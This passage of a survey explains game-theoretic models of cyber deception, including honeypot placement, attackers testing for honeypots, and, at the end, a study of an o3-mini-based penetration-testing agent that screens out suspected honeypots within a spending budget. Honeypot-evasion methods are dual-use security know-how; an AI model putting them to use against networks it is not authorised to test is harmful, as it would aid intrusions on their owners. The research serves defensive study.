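An attacker can also be wrong about the game itself. Peter Bennett used the term "hypergame" for a model in which the players hold different views of what game they are playing. Zhu and colleagues' version for computer security consists of three games: the true one, the one the attacker perceives and the one the defender perceives. The perceived games may differ from the true one in the available moves as well as the payoffs.

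If the intruder in the two-machine example has never heard of decoys, he believes the second machine is an empty server and that attacking it would gain him 0. He would actually lose 5.

| Intruder's payoff | He attacks A | He attacks B |
|---|---|---|
| Database at A | 10 | −5 (he thinks 0) |
| Database at B | −5 (he thinks 0) | 5 |

In the equilibrium of the game he perceives, the intruder attacks A one time in three and expects to gain 10/3. The defender knows both versions of the table. Against him, she loses (1/3) × 10 − (2/3) × 5 = 0 on average if she keeps the database at A, and 5/3 if she keeps it at B. So she keeps it at A, and his average gain is 0.

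This improves on the safe rule by only 1. If he does know about decoys and has learned where she keeps the database, he attacks A and takes 10, which is 9 more than she would lose under the safe rule. She should therefore rely on his ignorance only if she is more than 9/(1 + 9), or 90 per cent, sure of it. His ignorance also may not last, since he can learn that decoys exist from one visit to the decoy.

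In *Deception in 2 × 2 Games*, Brams (1977) found that in 22 per cent of games with two players and two actions each, at least one player can secure a better outcome only by deception. In 35 per cent, including some of the same games, deception can work even if the deceiver's play reveals it.

*Cyber Deception for Mission Surveillance via Hypergame-Theoretic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Cho and colleagues, 2026) simulates a fleet of surveillance drones under denial-of-service attack. The attacker chooses targets by the strength of their radio signals, without knowing which drones are decoys. The decoys, called "honey drones", transmit more strongly than the mission drones to draw his attacks, but this drains their batteries faster. Each decoy also runs deliberately vulnerable software and reports which port the attacker used, so that a lead drone can close that port on the others. The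 defender knows only partly how the attacker chooses his targets.

Wan and colleagues use a hypergame because these two partial views keep changing and may be wrong. A learning program on the lead drone sets the signal strengths by trial and error. Such programs learn slowly when the opponent also adapts, so the hypergame guides the program's early choices with estimates of how good each setting is, based on the defender's beliefs about the attacker. With honey drones, mission performance was up to twice that of existing defences without them, and energy use was low. This comparison measures the combined effect of the decoys and the method of controlling them, so we cannot tell from it how much the hypergame contributed.

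### Preparing for the wrong attacker

*Deceiving Cyber Adversaries* (Schlenker, Thakoor and colleagues, 2018) compares the two extremes, an attacker who knows the defender's whole scheme and one who knows nothing of it. In its zero-sum Cyber Deception Game, the attacker scans a network, and the defender chooses the configuration that each machine reports. A machine's true configuration determines its value to the attacker, but he sees only the reported one. Technical limits rule out some disguises, and the cost of those the defender uses must fit her budget. She commits first and cannot randomise, because administrators rarely reconfigure a network. The attacker then chooses a reported configuration and attacks a random machine among those that show it.

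In one example, a defender has three machines, worth 10, 0 and 6 to the attacker, and two appearances to give them. The machine worth 10 must have the first appearance and the machine worth 6 the second, but the worthless machine can have either. A "powerful" attacker knows how the defender assigns appearances, so he attacks the appearance whose machines have the higher average value. If the worthless machine has the first appearance, the averages are 5 and 6, and he gains 6. If it has the second, the averages are 10 and 3, and he gains 10. The defender should therefore give the worthless machine the first appearance.

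A "naive" attacker ranks the appearances in a fixed order that the defender knows and that her scheme does not affect. Suppose that the attacker in the example always prefers the second appearance.

| The defender's loss | Powerful attacker | Naive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Worthless machine has the first appearance | 6 | 6 |
| Worthless machine has the second appearance | 10 | 3 |

The defender loses 4 more than she had to if she prepares for a naive attacker and faces a powerful one, and 3 more if she makes the opposite mistake. She should therefore prepare for a naive attacker only if the probability of facing one exceeds 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

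Schlenker and colleagues tested both kinds of mistake on random networks of 5 to 20 machines. Against the powerful attacker, the plan designed for a naive attacker did significantly worse than the robust plan, except on the smallest networks. Against the naive attacker, the robust plan did much worse than the plan designed for that attacker. They drew the machines' values at random, so the results show that both mistakes hurt the defender, but not which would hurt a particular company more. They also gave the defender exact knowledge of the naive attacker's preferences, which favors the plan that relies on them.

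If one appearance fits every machine, the defender's best response to a powerful attacker is to give them all that appearance. The attacker then gets only the average value, which is the least the defender can hold him to. Otherwise the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a manageable time as the network grows. Schlenker and colleagues prove this by showing that a general solution would also solve the well-known hard problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Planning for a naive attacker is easy with an unlimited budget but NP-hard with a limited one.

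A heuristic takes the machines in random order, gives each the appearance that minimizes the value of the attacker's best option at that point, and repeats this for 1,000 orders. On networks of 15 machines it finished in under a second, and the attacker gained at most 3.4 per cent more than under the exact solution.

### Secrecy or disclosure

In a zero-sum game, no attacker can do better against the robust plan than the powerful attacker does, so the plan's guarantee holds even if the defender's rule leaks. *A Differentially Private Game Theoretic Approach for Deceiving Cyber Adversaries* (2020) seeks similar protection through differential privacy, a technique that adds measured random noise to data. The noise is meant to keep the defender's strategy unpredictable however well the attacker reasons, because, the paper argues, real attackers may easily defeat a defence built for simplified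 ones.

Outside zero-sum games, whether secrecy helps the defender depends on her policy. The defender of the 100 machines could make all 90 real ones look suspect, as well as the ten honeypots. She would then lose nothing to an attacker who judges by appearances, because he would leave every machine alone, but she would lose 1,500 to one who knew the policy, because he would attack all 100. Under her announced rule, which disguises 30 machines, she loses 1,200 to either attacker. Compared with that rule, the bluff reduces her loss by 1,200 if it works and increases it by 300 if it fails, so it is better on average when more than one attacker in five judges by appearances. The bluff has to be kept secret, but the announced rule has to be publicized, because an attacker who hasn't heard of it and ignores appearances will attack all 100 machines, and the disguises won't reduce her loss.

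Xu and colleagues mention a common argument for secrecy from earlier work, that guarding a target more heavily may lead the attacker to suspect that it is important. Their own results favour disclosing a carefully chosen part of the truth. The two positions are compatible because the argument for secrecy is about how valuable a target is, while their results are about disclosing whether it has a guard today.

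A defender who chooses secrecy should also consider the risk that the attacker will discover the deception and counter it. None of the studies surveyed in Davis (2016), *Deception in Game Theory*, addressed this risk. Davis then designed deceptions for a simulated air battle in which each pilot had seven options, weighing benefit, cost and risk together. Many of the best deceptions carried no risk by his measure, because the victim either could do nothing about the deception once he discovered it or could discover it only by deliberately choosing an option that looked worse to him. But each of the seven efficient deceptions that Davis found changed at least 94 of the game's 98 payoffs, which would be hard to maintain in practice.

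How many attackers are gullible is a question for experiments, and a defender who estimates the share from her own records may be misled. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* that a clever attacker can manipulate his attacks to deceive a defender who learns from them. For example, an intruder who deliberately falls for a few decoys may convince her that they work.

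## How many honeypots should a network have, and where?

In the signalling games, every real machine was equally valuable, so the defender could deter an attacker by raising the share of honeypots. Machines in real networks differ in value, from customer databases to ordinary desktop computers, and believable honeypots are expensive to run. The defender therefore has to decide how many honeypots to buy and which machines they should resemble.

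### Which server to copy

Suppose, as an illustration, that a network has two servers, worth 10 and 5 to an attacker, and the defender can add one honeypot that looks exactly like either server. The attacker knows what the real servers are worth and that one of the three machines he sees is a honeypot. He neither gains nor loses anything by attacking a honeypot, so he always attacks something.

If the honeypot imitates the server worth 10, the attacker sees two machines that look worth 10 and one that looks worth 5. Attacking either of the first two earns him 10/2 = 5 on average, and attacking the third earns him 5 for certain, so the honeypot cuts his best expected gain from 10 to 5. If it imitates the server worth 5 instead, he can still pick out the server worth 10, and his best expected gain stays at 10.

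The same honeypot reduces the attacker's gain much less when the servers are worth 10 and 9. If it imitates the first server, the attacker targets the second and gains 9. A second honeypot should then imitate the second server, which reduces the expected gain to 5 from attacking the first and 4.5 from attacking the second. If both honeypots imitated the first server, the attacker would still gain 9 from the second.

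In general, if a server worth v has h honeypot copies, the attacker's expected gain from attacking one of these 1 + h machines is v/(1 + h). The next honeypot should copy the server for which this gain is highest. The table shows the attacker's best expected gain when the defender places her honeypots this way.

| Honeypots | Servers worth 10 and 5 | Servers worth 10 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
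| 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.3 |

Suppose each honeypot costs the defender 2, and she also loses whatever the attacker gains. If the servers are worth 10 and 5, she should buy one honeypot, for a total loss of 7. If they are worth 10 and 9, she should buy two, for a total loss of 9, even though buying only one would raise her loss from 10 to 11. In the second case, she would buy none if she considered honeypots one at a time and stopped when the next one didn't reduce her total loss.

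### A honeypot that looks too good

*Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Honeypot Selection in Computer Networks* (Píbil, Lisý and colleagues, 2012) studies an attacker who knows how many honeypots there are and how common each kind of server is, but not what this defender's real servers are worth. In the paper's example, the real servers are worth 4 and 3. A honeypot that looks worth 5 would catch a naive attacker, but a more careful one might suspect it is a honeypot because it looks so valuable, and attack the server worth 4 instead.

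In their honeypot selection game, the real servers have random values. The defender sees these values and chooses an apparent value for each honeypot. The attacker then sees all the values, in no particular order, and attacks one machine. He gains its value if it is real and nothing if it is a honeypot, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. Píbil and colleagues concede that real conflicts are not always zero-sum, but the assumption makes the game faster to solve and gives the defender a guarantee against any opponent, rational or not.

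The smallest version has one real server, equally likely to be worth 1 or 2, and one honeypot that can look like either kind. Without the honeypot, the attacker would gain 1.5 on average. The next table compares three ways of using it. (The rules come from the paper, and the averages are illustrative arithmetic.)

| Apparent value of the honeypot | Attacker's average gain |
|---|---|
| Always 2 | 1 |
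| 1 or 2 at random | 0.875 |
| The same as the real server | 0.75 |

Always choosing 2 works badly because an attacker who sees a 1 and a 2 then knows that the 1 is real.

Píbil and colleagues find the best strategy by linear programming, a standard method for minimizing a weighted sum under constraints that are themselves weighted sums. In the small game, let a be the probability that the honeypot shows 2 when the real server is worth 1, and b the probability that it shows 1 when the real server is worth 2. The program minimizes v₁₁ + v₁₂ + v₂₂, where

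v₁₁ ≥ (1 − a)/4,
v₁₂ ≥ a/2 and v₁₂ ≥ b,
v₂₂ ≥ (1 − b)/2.

Each v is the attacker's expected gain when he sees that pair of values, multiplied by the probability that he sees it. v₁₂ has two constraints because he can attack either the 1 or the 2. Since v₁₂ must be at least the average of a/2 and b, the total cannot fall below 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75. Copying the real server (a = b = 0) reaches that minimum.

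With more servers, the defender may need to randomise. Suppose she has two real servers and one honeypot, and the real values are equally likely to be 4 and 4, 4 and 3, or 3 and 3. If she always copies her most valuable server, an attacker who sees 4, 4 and 3 knows that the 3 is real and attacks it. His average gain is (8/3 + 3 + 2)/3, or about 2.56. She does better by making the honeypot look like a 3 one time in four when both her servers are worth 4. The attacker can then no longer be sure that the 3 is real, and his average gain falls to about 2.33, the lowest she can achieve.

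Píbil and colleagues solved games with five real servers, four possible values and up to five honeypots. They compared the equilibrium strategy with choosing the honeypots' values at random and with always choosing the highest value. Honeypots after the first helped the defender very little when she always chose the highest value, and only slightly more when she chose values at random. Under the equilibrium strategy, each added honeypot continued to reduce the attacker's gain substantially. The defender hardly ever imitated the least valuable servers in equilibrium, and imitated the second-lowest kind mainly when she had many honeypots. The mix of values changed little with the number of honeypots, so they suggest that administrators could use roughly the same proportions however many honeypots they have.

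An attacker who chose the most valuable-looking machine did as well against the equilibrium defence as one who played optimally. The defence therefore doesn't depend on the attacker being naive.

These results come from small networks because the linear program grows exponentially with the number of machines. With v possible values and n machines, it may have to consider up to v^n appearances of the network. For four values, that is about a million appearances with ten machines and about a trillion with twenty. *Game-theoretic Foundations for the Strategic Use of Honeypots in Network Security* (Kiekintveld, Lisy and Pibil, 2015) presents this game and two extensions. In one, the attacker can probe machines before attacking, and in the other, he moves through the network in several steps.

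### Honeypots along the attacker's route

An attack graph is a map of the ways an attacker can move through a network. In its simplest form, each point is a machine, and an arrow from one machine to another means that an attacker who controls the first can break into the second. The attacker starts at an entry point and follows the arrows to a target.

*Honeypot Allocation for Cyber Deception in Dynamic Tactical Networks* (Sayed, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) models placement on such a graph as a zero-sum game. The defender places honeypots on arrows, up to a fixed budget, and each one reduces the defender's payoff. The attacker chooses a whole route. Both know the graph and the value of each machine. At each step of the route, the defender gains a multiple of the next machine's value if the arrow has a honeypot and loses a multiple of it otherwise.

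*Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies*, which uses the same game, includes a sample network small enough to solve by hand. After one machine has left the network, the entry point leads to one intermediate machine worth 30, which leads to two targets worth 100 each. The defender has one honeypot. She gains 10 times the value of the machine the attacker was trying to reach if she catches him, and loses 5 times that value if she misses him. Small fixed costs add 7 to every payoff.

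| Defender's payoff | Attacker heads for target 1 | Attacker heads for target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypot before the intermediate machine | −193 | −193 |
| Honeypot before target 1 | 857 | −643 |
| Honeypot before target 2 | −643 | 857 |

If the defender always guards the same target, the attacker goes to the other and she gets −643. If she guards the intermediate machine, which he can't avoid, she gets −193, because in this model he continues to a target after hitting the honeypot. She does best by choosing between the two targets at random with equal probability, which gives her an average of (857 − 643)/2 = 107 whichever he attacks. The paper's sample data also give 107 as the value of the game, but list the strategy as a 35 to 65 split, presumably as a placeholder. Against that split, the attacker would attack target 1 and reduce her average to −118.

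Working out where to put honeypots in a larger network requires a computer, and the number of possible placements soon becomes a problem. A defender with a budget of H honeypots can choose any set of up to H of the network's m arrows.

| Budget | Placements on 20 arrows | Placements on 40 arrows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 41 |
| 2 | 211 | 821 |
| 3 | 1,351 | 10,701 |
| 5 | 21,700 | 760,099 |

The solver needs a payoff for every combination of a placement and a route, and the number of routes also grows quickly with the size of the network.

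Sayed and colleagues model military networks whose machines move around and lose contact with each other. In their Markov game, the network changes randomly from one state to another, and the players face a new honeypot placement game in each state. The defender plans for likely departures from the start so that she has fewer honeypots to move later. In simulations, this approach did better than other ways of allocating honeypots, especially against an attacker who did not anticipate the changes.

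Durkota, Lisý and colleagues, in *Optimal Network Security Hardening Using Attack Graph Games*, model the attack more realistically. Each step has a cost and may fail, in which case the attacker can try another way in. The defender adds honeypots that duplicate existing kinds of machine. The attacker knows how many machines of each kind are honeypots but not which ones, and touching a honeypot ends the attack. Durkota and colleagues find the attacker's best plan by turning the attack graph into a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choices in which each action brings a cost or reward and the next state depends partly on chance.

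In one of their graphs, he can get into the network by emailing malicious software to a workstation, which works 23 per cent of the time, or by breaking through the firewall, which works 27 per cent of the time. Getting in earns him 100, and reaching the database earns him another 1,000. His best plan is to try the email first, and it is worth 279 to him. The table adds one honeypot to this graph, assuming that there is one real machine of each kind. (The figures with honeypots are illustrative arithmetic.)

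| Kind of machine copied | Value of the attacker's best plan | His first step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 279 | Email |
| Workstation | 223 | Firewall |
| Firewall | 211 | Email |
| Database | 157 | Email |

Copying the database helps most because both attack routes lead to it and it holds most of the reward. Copying the workstation makes the attacker try the firewall first, which recovers some of his loss. If there were twenty real workstations instead of one, a single false one would lower the value of his plan only to 273.

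### Predicting the answer with a language model

Whenever a machine leaves the network, the solver has to list the placements and routes again and recompute the equilibrium. *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* tests whether a language model can predict the new equilibrium instead. The researchers started with 270 random networks of 8 to 25 machines, removed intermediate machines one at a time, and solved each resulting game by linear programming. They used 1,047 of the 3,015 solved games to fine-tune six freely downloadable models (train them further on this one task) and 1,524 to test them.

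Each model had to give a probability for every possible placement. The study scored the answers by their exploitability gap, which is the defender's payoff at equilibrium minus the defender's payoff when the attacker responds as well as he can. In the sample network, the 35 to 65 split has a gap of 107 − (−118) = 225. The table gives average gaps for several methods, separately for removals that closed an attack route and those that did not.

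| Method | All removals | Route closed | No route closed | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-programming solver | 9 | 7 | 11 | 0.1 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 217 | 433 | 91 | 2.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 257 | 480 | 128 | 2.1 |
| Equal probability for every placement | 480 | 451 | 497 | under 0.001 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, not fine-tuned | 511 | 531 | 499 | 1.3 |
| Honeypot on the most central arrows | 636 | 563 | 679 | under 0.001 |

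Fine-tuning improved all six models, and five of them then did better than choosing each placement with equal probability. No model did so without fine-tuning, including four commercial ones, although these came from the companies' cheaper ranges. Putting the honeypot at what looks like the most central point in the network did worse than equal probabilities because the attacker could predict the location and go around it.

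Most of the improvement came from removals that closed no route and so hardly changed the right answer. The study also split its data by example rather than by network, so a model could be trained on a network with one irrelevant machine missing, tested on the same network with another missing, and score well by repeating the earlier answer. When the removal did close a route, only Mistral beat equal probabilities (433 against 451). The results are weak evidence that the models can work out a new equilibrium when the network changes in a way that matters.

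The models were also slower than the solver they were meant to replace, and 28 per cent of the answers from the best two were not valid sets of probabilities. The study argues that the models will become faster than the solver as the budget grows, but it tested only a budget of one honeypot. Its argument also assumes that a model is given only a description of the network and lists only the placements the defender should use. In the experiment, the models were given every placement and output a probability for each, so their computation would also grow with the number of placements.

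### When the inputs are wrong

All these models need a value for each machine, and those that use attack graphs also need the possible routes and the attacker's likely targets. Durkota and colleagues build their graphs with software that scans a network for known weaknesses. They suggest estimating the cost and success rate of each step from public vulnerability scores, past attacks, practice attacks or the administrator's judgement. In Sayed and colleagues' model, the defender identifies the likely targets from earlier attack reports or expert opinion.

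A defender who misjudges a machine's value can choose the wrong number of honeypots and put them in the wrong places. In the first example, a defender who thinks her second server is worth 5 will buy one honeypot and expect to lose 5 to the attacker. If that server is really worth 9, she loses 9. Suppose instead that she already has two honeypots. On her estimate, she loses 5 whether she copies the first server twice or copies each server once. But if the second server is worth 9, copying the first server twice loses her 9, while copying each server once still loses her only 5, so she should copy each once.

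In the sample network with two targets, the coin toss is best only if the intermediate machine is worth less than 50. Above that, the defender should always put the honeypot in front of that machine. She should also put the honeypot there if touching it ends the attack, as Durkota and colleagues assume, because she would then catch every intruder before he reached a target and earn about 300 instead of 107.

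Mistakes about what the attacker wants matter less in a zero-sum game, as long as the payoffs correctly state the defender's losses. The equilibrium limits her expected loss whatever his goals are, though she might do better if she knew them. The game of Durkota and colleagues is not zero-sum, because each side also counts its own costs, and the best placement in it depends on predicting the attacker's plan. In their graph, copying the database is the best use of one honeypot against an attacker who wants the data. But it does nothing against an attacker who only wants to get into the network, whose best plan is worth 38 with or without it. Copying the firewall instead would reduce that to 28.

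The advice also depends on whether the attacker can recognize a honeypot. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) studies placement in networks that run Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organization's users and computers. It considers one attacker who cannot tell honeypots from ordinary machines and takes the shortest route, and another who detects every honeypot. The first attacker may encounter a honeypot on his route, but honeypots can at most force the second to take a detour.

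## What changes when the attacker can test for a honeypot?

In the signalling games discussed so far, the attacker could judge a machine only by its appearance and by what he knew of the defender's habits. Real attackers also look for signs that the appearance is false. These signs are unreliable, since a good honeypot may show none and an ordinary machine may behave oddly. Pawlick and Zhu added them to the signalling game in 2015, and Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu derived the equilibria of the extended game in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018).

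### An alarm after the signal

The extended game has one more step. After the defender chooses how a machine looks, and before the attacker decides what to do, he runs a test that either raises an alarm or doesn't. Two numbers describe the test:

- The true-positive rate is the chance of an alarm when the machine's appearance is false.
- The false-positive rate is the chance of an alarm when its appearance is true.

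Both players know these rates, but neither controls the result. If the rates are equal, the attacker learns nothing from the alarm and the game is an ordinary signalling game. If the true-positive rate is 100 per cent and the false-positive rate is zero, he always learns the machine's type.

An alarm is evidence of deception, so it suggests that a machine that looks real is a honeypot, or that one that looks like a honeypot is real.

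The attacker uses Bayes' rule twice. The machine's appearance s first gives him a belief b that it is a honeypot, as in the ordinary signalling game. The result e of the test then changes this belief to b′:

b′ = P(e | honeypot, s) × b / [P(e | honeypot, s) × b + P(e | real, s) × (1 − b)]

In the earlier network of fifteen machines, a real-looking appearance lowered the attacker's belief from 40 to 25 per cent. Suppose he now has a test with a true-positive rate of 80 per cent and a false-positive rate of 10 per cent. If it raises no alarm, his belief falls again, to (0.2 × 0.25)/(0.2 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.75), or about 7 per cent. If it raises one, his belief jumps to 73 per cent. (These rates are illustrative, as are the payoffs below unless a source is named.)

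### From 25 to 60 per cent

Without a test, an attacker who gains 10 from attacking a real machine and loses 30 from attacking a honeypot stays away once more than 25 per cent of identical-looking machines are honeypots. Now suppose all the machines look real and the attacker has the test just described, which flags 80 per cent of honeypots and 10 per cent of real machines. The table shows the results for 100 machines, 40 of which are honeypots.

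| Test result | Honeypots | Real machines | Chance that a machine is a honeypot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 | 6 | 84% |
| Not flagged | 8 | 54 | 13% |

An unflagged machine is a honeypot with probability 0.08/0.62, or about 13 per cent, so the attacker attacks all 62 unflagged machines. He gains 10 from each of the 54 real machines and loses 30 on each of the 8 honeypots, which leaves him with 540 − 240 = 300. Without the test, he would have left and earned nothing.

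To deter him from attacking unflagged machines, the defender needs a share of honeypots h such that

h × 0.2 × 30 > (1 − h) × 0.9 × 10,

which means more than 60 per cent. With nine real machines, she needs 14 honeypots instead of four. If the test missed only 5 per cent of honeypots instead of 20, she would need 55.

When fewer than 4 per cent of machines are honeypots, the test makes no difference. Even a flagged machine is likely enough to be real that it is worth attacking, so the attacker attacks everything. The next table shows his average payoff per machine in the network.

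| Share of honeypots | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 10% | 6 | 7.5 |
| 25% | 0 | 5.25 |
| 40% | 0 | 3 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 |

The test is worth most to the attacker when 25 per cent of targets are honeypots. A defender who buys just enough honeypots to deter attackers who have no test therefore gives them the strongest reason to get one.

### How the defender responds to the test

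The defender can also change what her machines look like. When all 100 look real, she has a reason to change the appearance of at least one, however the attacker treats machines that look like honeypots. He attacks each real machine 90 per cent of the time when they all look real. If she makes a real machine look like a honeypot, and he attacks such machines only when the alarm exposes the disguise, he attacks it 80 per cent of the time. If he never attacks such machines, the disguise protects it completely. If he always attacks them, she will make her honeypots look like honeypots instead.

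Pawlick and colleagues prove that, for this reason, pooling fails over a middle range of honeypot shares, except when the test's two kinds of error are equally likely. In that range, the defender randomises how machines look. Under their equilibrium conditions, with 40 honeypots among 100 machines, she makes about 58 per cent of the real machines look like honeypots and 94 per cent of the honeypots look real. The attacker attacks 82 per cent of the real machines and 18 per cent of the honeypots, and earns 273 instead of 300. The defender still needs more than 60 per cent honeypots to deter him completely.

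In the honeypot example of Pawlick and colleagues, the signal is how active a machine appears. Real machines are normally active and honeypots inactive, but the defender can fake either. The attacker gains 15 from a real machine and loses 22 on a honeypot, and his test has a true-positive rate of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 30 per cent. The equilibrium depends on the share of honeypots. (The 83 per cent boundary comes from applying their formula.)

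| Share of honeypots | How the machines look | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 9% | All active or all inactive | Attacks them all |
| 9–19% | All active | Attacks them all |
| 19–67% | A mixture | Uses both the appearance and the test |
| 67–83% | All inactive | Leaves them all alone |
| Above 83% | All active or all inactive | Leaves them all alone |

When 28 per cent of the machines are honeypots, for example, the defender makes about half of her honeypots look active and 9 per cent of her real machines look inactive. The attacker trusts a machine's appearance unless the test raises an alarm, in which case he acts against the appearance about five times in six. Without a test, he would leave once honeypots made up more than about 41 per cent of the machines, and the test raises that threshold to 67 per cent.

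*Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security using Signaling Games* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2017), an earlier summary of the model, claims that evidence forces the defender to be truthful most of the time. The 2018 paper limits this claim to "aggressive" tests, which raise false alarms more often than they miss deception. It proves that, if a wrong guess hurts the attacker equally for both types of machine, an aggressive test makes at least half of all appearances truthful wherever the equilibrium is unique. A "conservative" test, which misses deception more often than it raises false alarms, makes at most half of them truthful.

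More honesty doesn't necessarily help the attacker, though. The test in the first example is conservative. Another test might catch 90 per cent of false appearances and wrongly flag 20 per cent of true ones. With equal stakes and a mixed equilibrium, 18 per cent of appearances are truthful under the first test and 82 per cent under the second. Yet the attacker identifies 82 per cent of machines correctly with either test, because he knows how often the defender lies and allows for it. A test that catches 85 per cent of false appearances and wrongly flags 15 per cent of true ones would raise this to 85 per cent. Simulations by Pawlick and colleagues likewise suggest that, for a given difference between the two rates, the attacker does best when both kinds of error are equally likely.

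### When detection helps both sides

The attacker never does worse with a test than without one. For each type of machine, the defender wants him to make the choice that is worse for him, so she chooses how machines appear as she would in a zero-sum game. In such a game, free information cannot hurt a player who can ignore it. When her payoffs are not the exact opposite of his, the test can help her too.

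Suppose a network has 80 real machines and 20 honeypots that look real. The attacker has the usual payoffs of 10 and 30, but the defender loses 100 from each break-in and gains 10 from each attack on a honeypot. The attacker's test again flags 80 per cent of honeypots and 10 per cent of real machines.

| | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| Real machines he attacks | 80 | 72 |
| Honeypots he attacks | 20 | 4 |
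| He earns | 200 | 600 |
| She loses | 7,800 | 7,160 |

The test steers the attacker away from 16 honeypots, which leaves the defender 160 worse off. But it also wrongly flags eight real machines as honeypots, and avoiding those break-ins reduces her loss by 800. If she could also disguise machines, her loss would fall further, to about 6,509.

This example shows when both sides gain. Let G and L be the attacker's gain from a real machine and loss on a honeypot, and let D and W be the defender's loss from a break-in and gain from an attack on a honeypot. Without the test, the attacker must find it worthwhile to attack everything. With it, let r be the number of honeypots he leaves alone for each real machine he leaves alone. The test helps him if r × L is more than G, and it helps her if r × W is less than D. Both gain if

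G/L < r < D/W.

In the example, r is 16/8 = 2, which lies between 1/3 and 10. In a zero-sum game, D equals G and W equals L, so the two limits are the same and no r can lie between them. Both players can therefore gain only if the defender worries more about break-ins, relative to what she learns from honeypots, than a zero-sum game allows.

Pawlick and Zhu's payoffs meet this condition. Their defender is 11 worse off if the attacker breaks into a real machine than if he leaves it alone, and she earns 5 when he attacks a honeypot, so D/W is 2.2. For the attacker, G/L is 15/22, or about 0.7. Pawlick and Zhu find that a test with a true-positive rate of 80 per cent and a false-positive rate of 50 per cent benefits both sides when honeypots make up between about 30 and 40 per cent of the network. At 35 per cent, for example, their payoffs imply that the test raises the attacker's average payoff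 per machine from 2.05 to 3.04 and the defender's from −4.75 to −3.08. At 50 per cent, an attacker without a test would leave, and the same test lowers the defender's payoff from 0.5 to about −2.

The defender can do better when the attacker has a more accurate test. Pawlick and colleagues compared three tests and found that the defender did best against the most accurate one when 10 per cent of machines were honeypots, but against the least accurate one when 40 per cent were. At 10 per cent, an attacker with a poor test ignores it and attacks everything, while one with a better test spares some machines. The defender benefits only when the test's mistakes lead the attacker to spare real machines, so a perfect test would not help her.

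Pawlick and colleagues conclude that defenders should not always try to eliminate the clues that reveal deception, but this advice assumes a fixed number of honeypots. With the 2015 payoffs and no test, a defender who can add honeypots freely would make just over 40 per cent of her machines honeypots, deter every attack and earn 0.59 per machine. Against the test with rates of 80 and 50 per cent, she would need just over 52 per cent and would earn only 0.48. The clues therefore help a defender who has too few honeypots and can't add more. The model also assumes that disguises are free and that both players know the test's error rates. An attacker who overrates his test will attack too many unflagged honeypots, and one who doesn't trust it will ignore it.

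### An attacker who learns from experience

*Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* models a defender who chooses how many honeypots to run and an attacker who can't test individual machines but learns the defender's habits over many encounters. A fixed share of the real machines are busy, and the defender decides how often her honeypots act busy. Her best share of honeypots is always at one of the model's two thresholds. Up to a threshold, each extra honeypot brings in more from attacks than it costs to run. Beyond the second threshold, the attacker attacks so rarely that another honeypot only adds to her costs.

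In the paper's simulations, an attack on a real machine costs the defender 40 if the machine is busy and 20 if it is quiet. An attack on a honeypot earns her 100 if it is busy and 10 if it is quiet. Each honeypot costs 5 to maintain and another 80 to keep busy, and each attack costs the attacker 10. The table compares two networks, with the defender's payoff divided by the number of real machines. (The last row is arithmetic from these payoffs.)

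| | Half of the real machines busy | 85% of the real machines busy |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen share of honeypots | 28.9% | 17.8% |
| Honeypots that act busy | 35% | All |
| What the attacker does | Attacks 80% of busy machines and no quiet ones | Attacks everything |
| Defender's payoff | −17.9 | −33.5 |
| Her payoff without honeypots | −30 | −37 |

For every 100 real machines, the defender would run about 41 honeypots in the first network and 22 in the second. The honeypots reduce her loss by 40 per cent in the first network but by only 9 per cent in the second, where she accepts that the attacker will attack everything. In the paper's account of the second simulation, the attacker avoids quiet machines, but this conflicts with the paper's own equilibrium, where all the quiet machines are real and he should attack them. The best policy switches from the second threshold to the first when about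 79 per cent of the real machines are busy.

The players reach these equilibria by fictitious play, a learning rule in which each player expects the other to keep choosing each action as often as in the past, and chooses the best response to that. The attacker already knows the share of honeypots and how many real machines are busy, so he can work out how the honeypots behave from the total number of busy machines. For example, suppose 40 of 100 machines are honeypots and half of the 60 real ones are busy. If the attacker sees 50 busy machines, 20 of them must be honeypots.

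The paper proves that the frequencies of both players' choices converge to the equilibrium. The proof rewrites the game as a table with two options for the honeypot and four plans for the attacker, then applies a known theorem about games of this form. It requires the defender to set the share of honeypots slightly above or below the threshold, because the game has several equilibria at the threshold itself. It also excludes one share of busy real machines, 25 per cent with these payoffs.

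In the first network, the attacker's frequencies took about 10,000 rounds to settle, and the defender's average payoff took up to 20,000. A single intruder would rarely examine that many machines, although a program that scans the internet might. Either would also have to know the share of honeypots in advance, which is one of the things an attacker would most need to learn.

### A language-model agent with a spending limit

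Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, tested how well a software attacker could use imperfect evidence of this kind. They built an isolated network at Pennsylvania State University with eight honeypots and twelve deliberately vulnerable real machines. The attacker was an agent based on o3-mini, a language model OpenAI released in January 2025. It had $1 to $5 to spend on running the model, and its goal was to break into as many real machines as possible and confirm that they were real.

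The researchers compared three policies:

- Under the random policy, the agent chose a machine at random for each attempt.
- Under the equal-split policy, it divided the budget equally among the machines.
- Under the full policy, it screened out suspected honeypots before attacking and ranked the remaining machines. The ranking favoured machines that seemed real and had serious weaknesses, and moved a machine down as spending on it grew. After breaking in, the agent ran a second check and left if the machine seemed to be a honeypot.

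The table gives the average number of real machines that the agent confirmed, over three runs for each policy and budget.

| Budget | Random | Equal split | Full policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| $2 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
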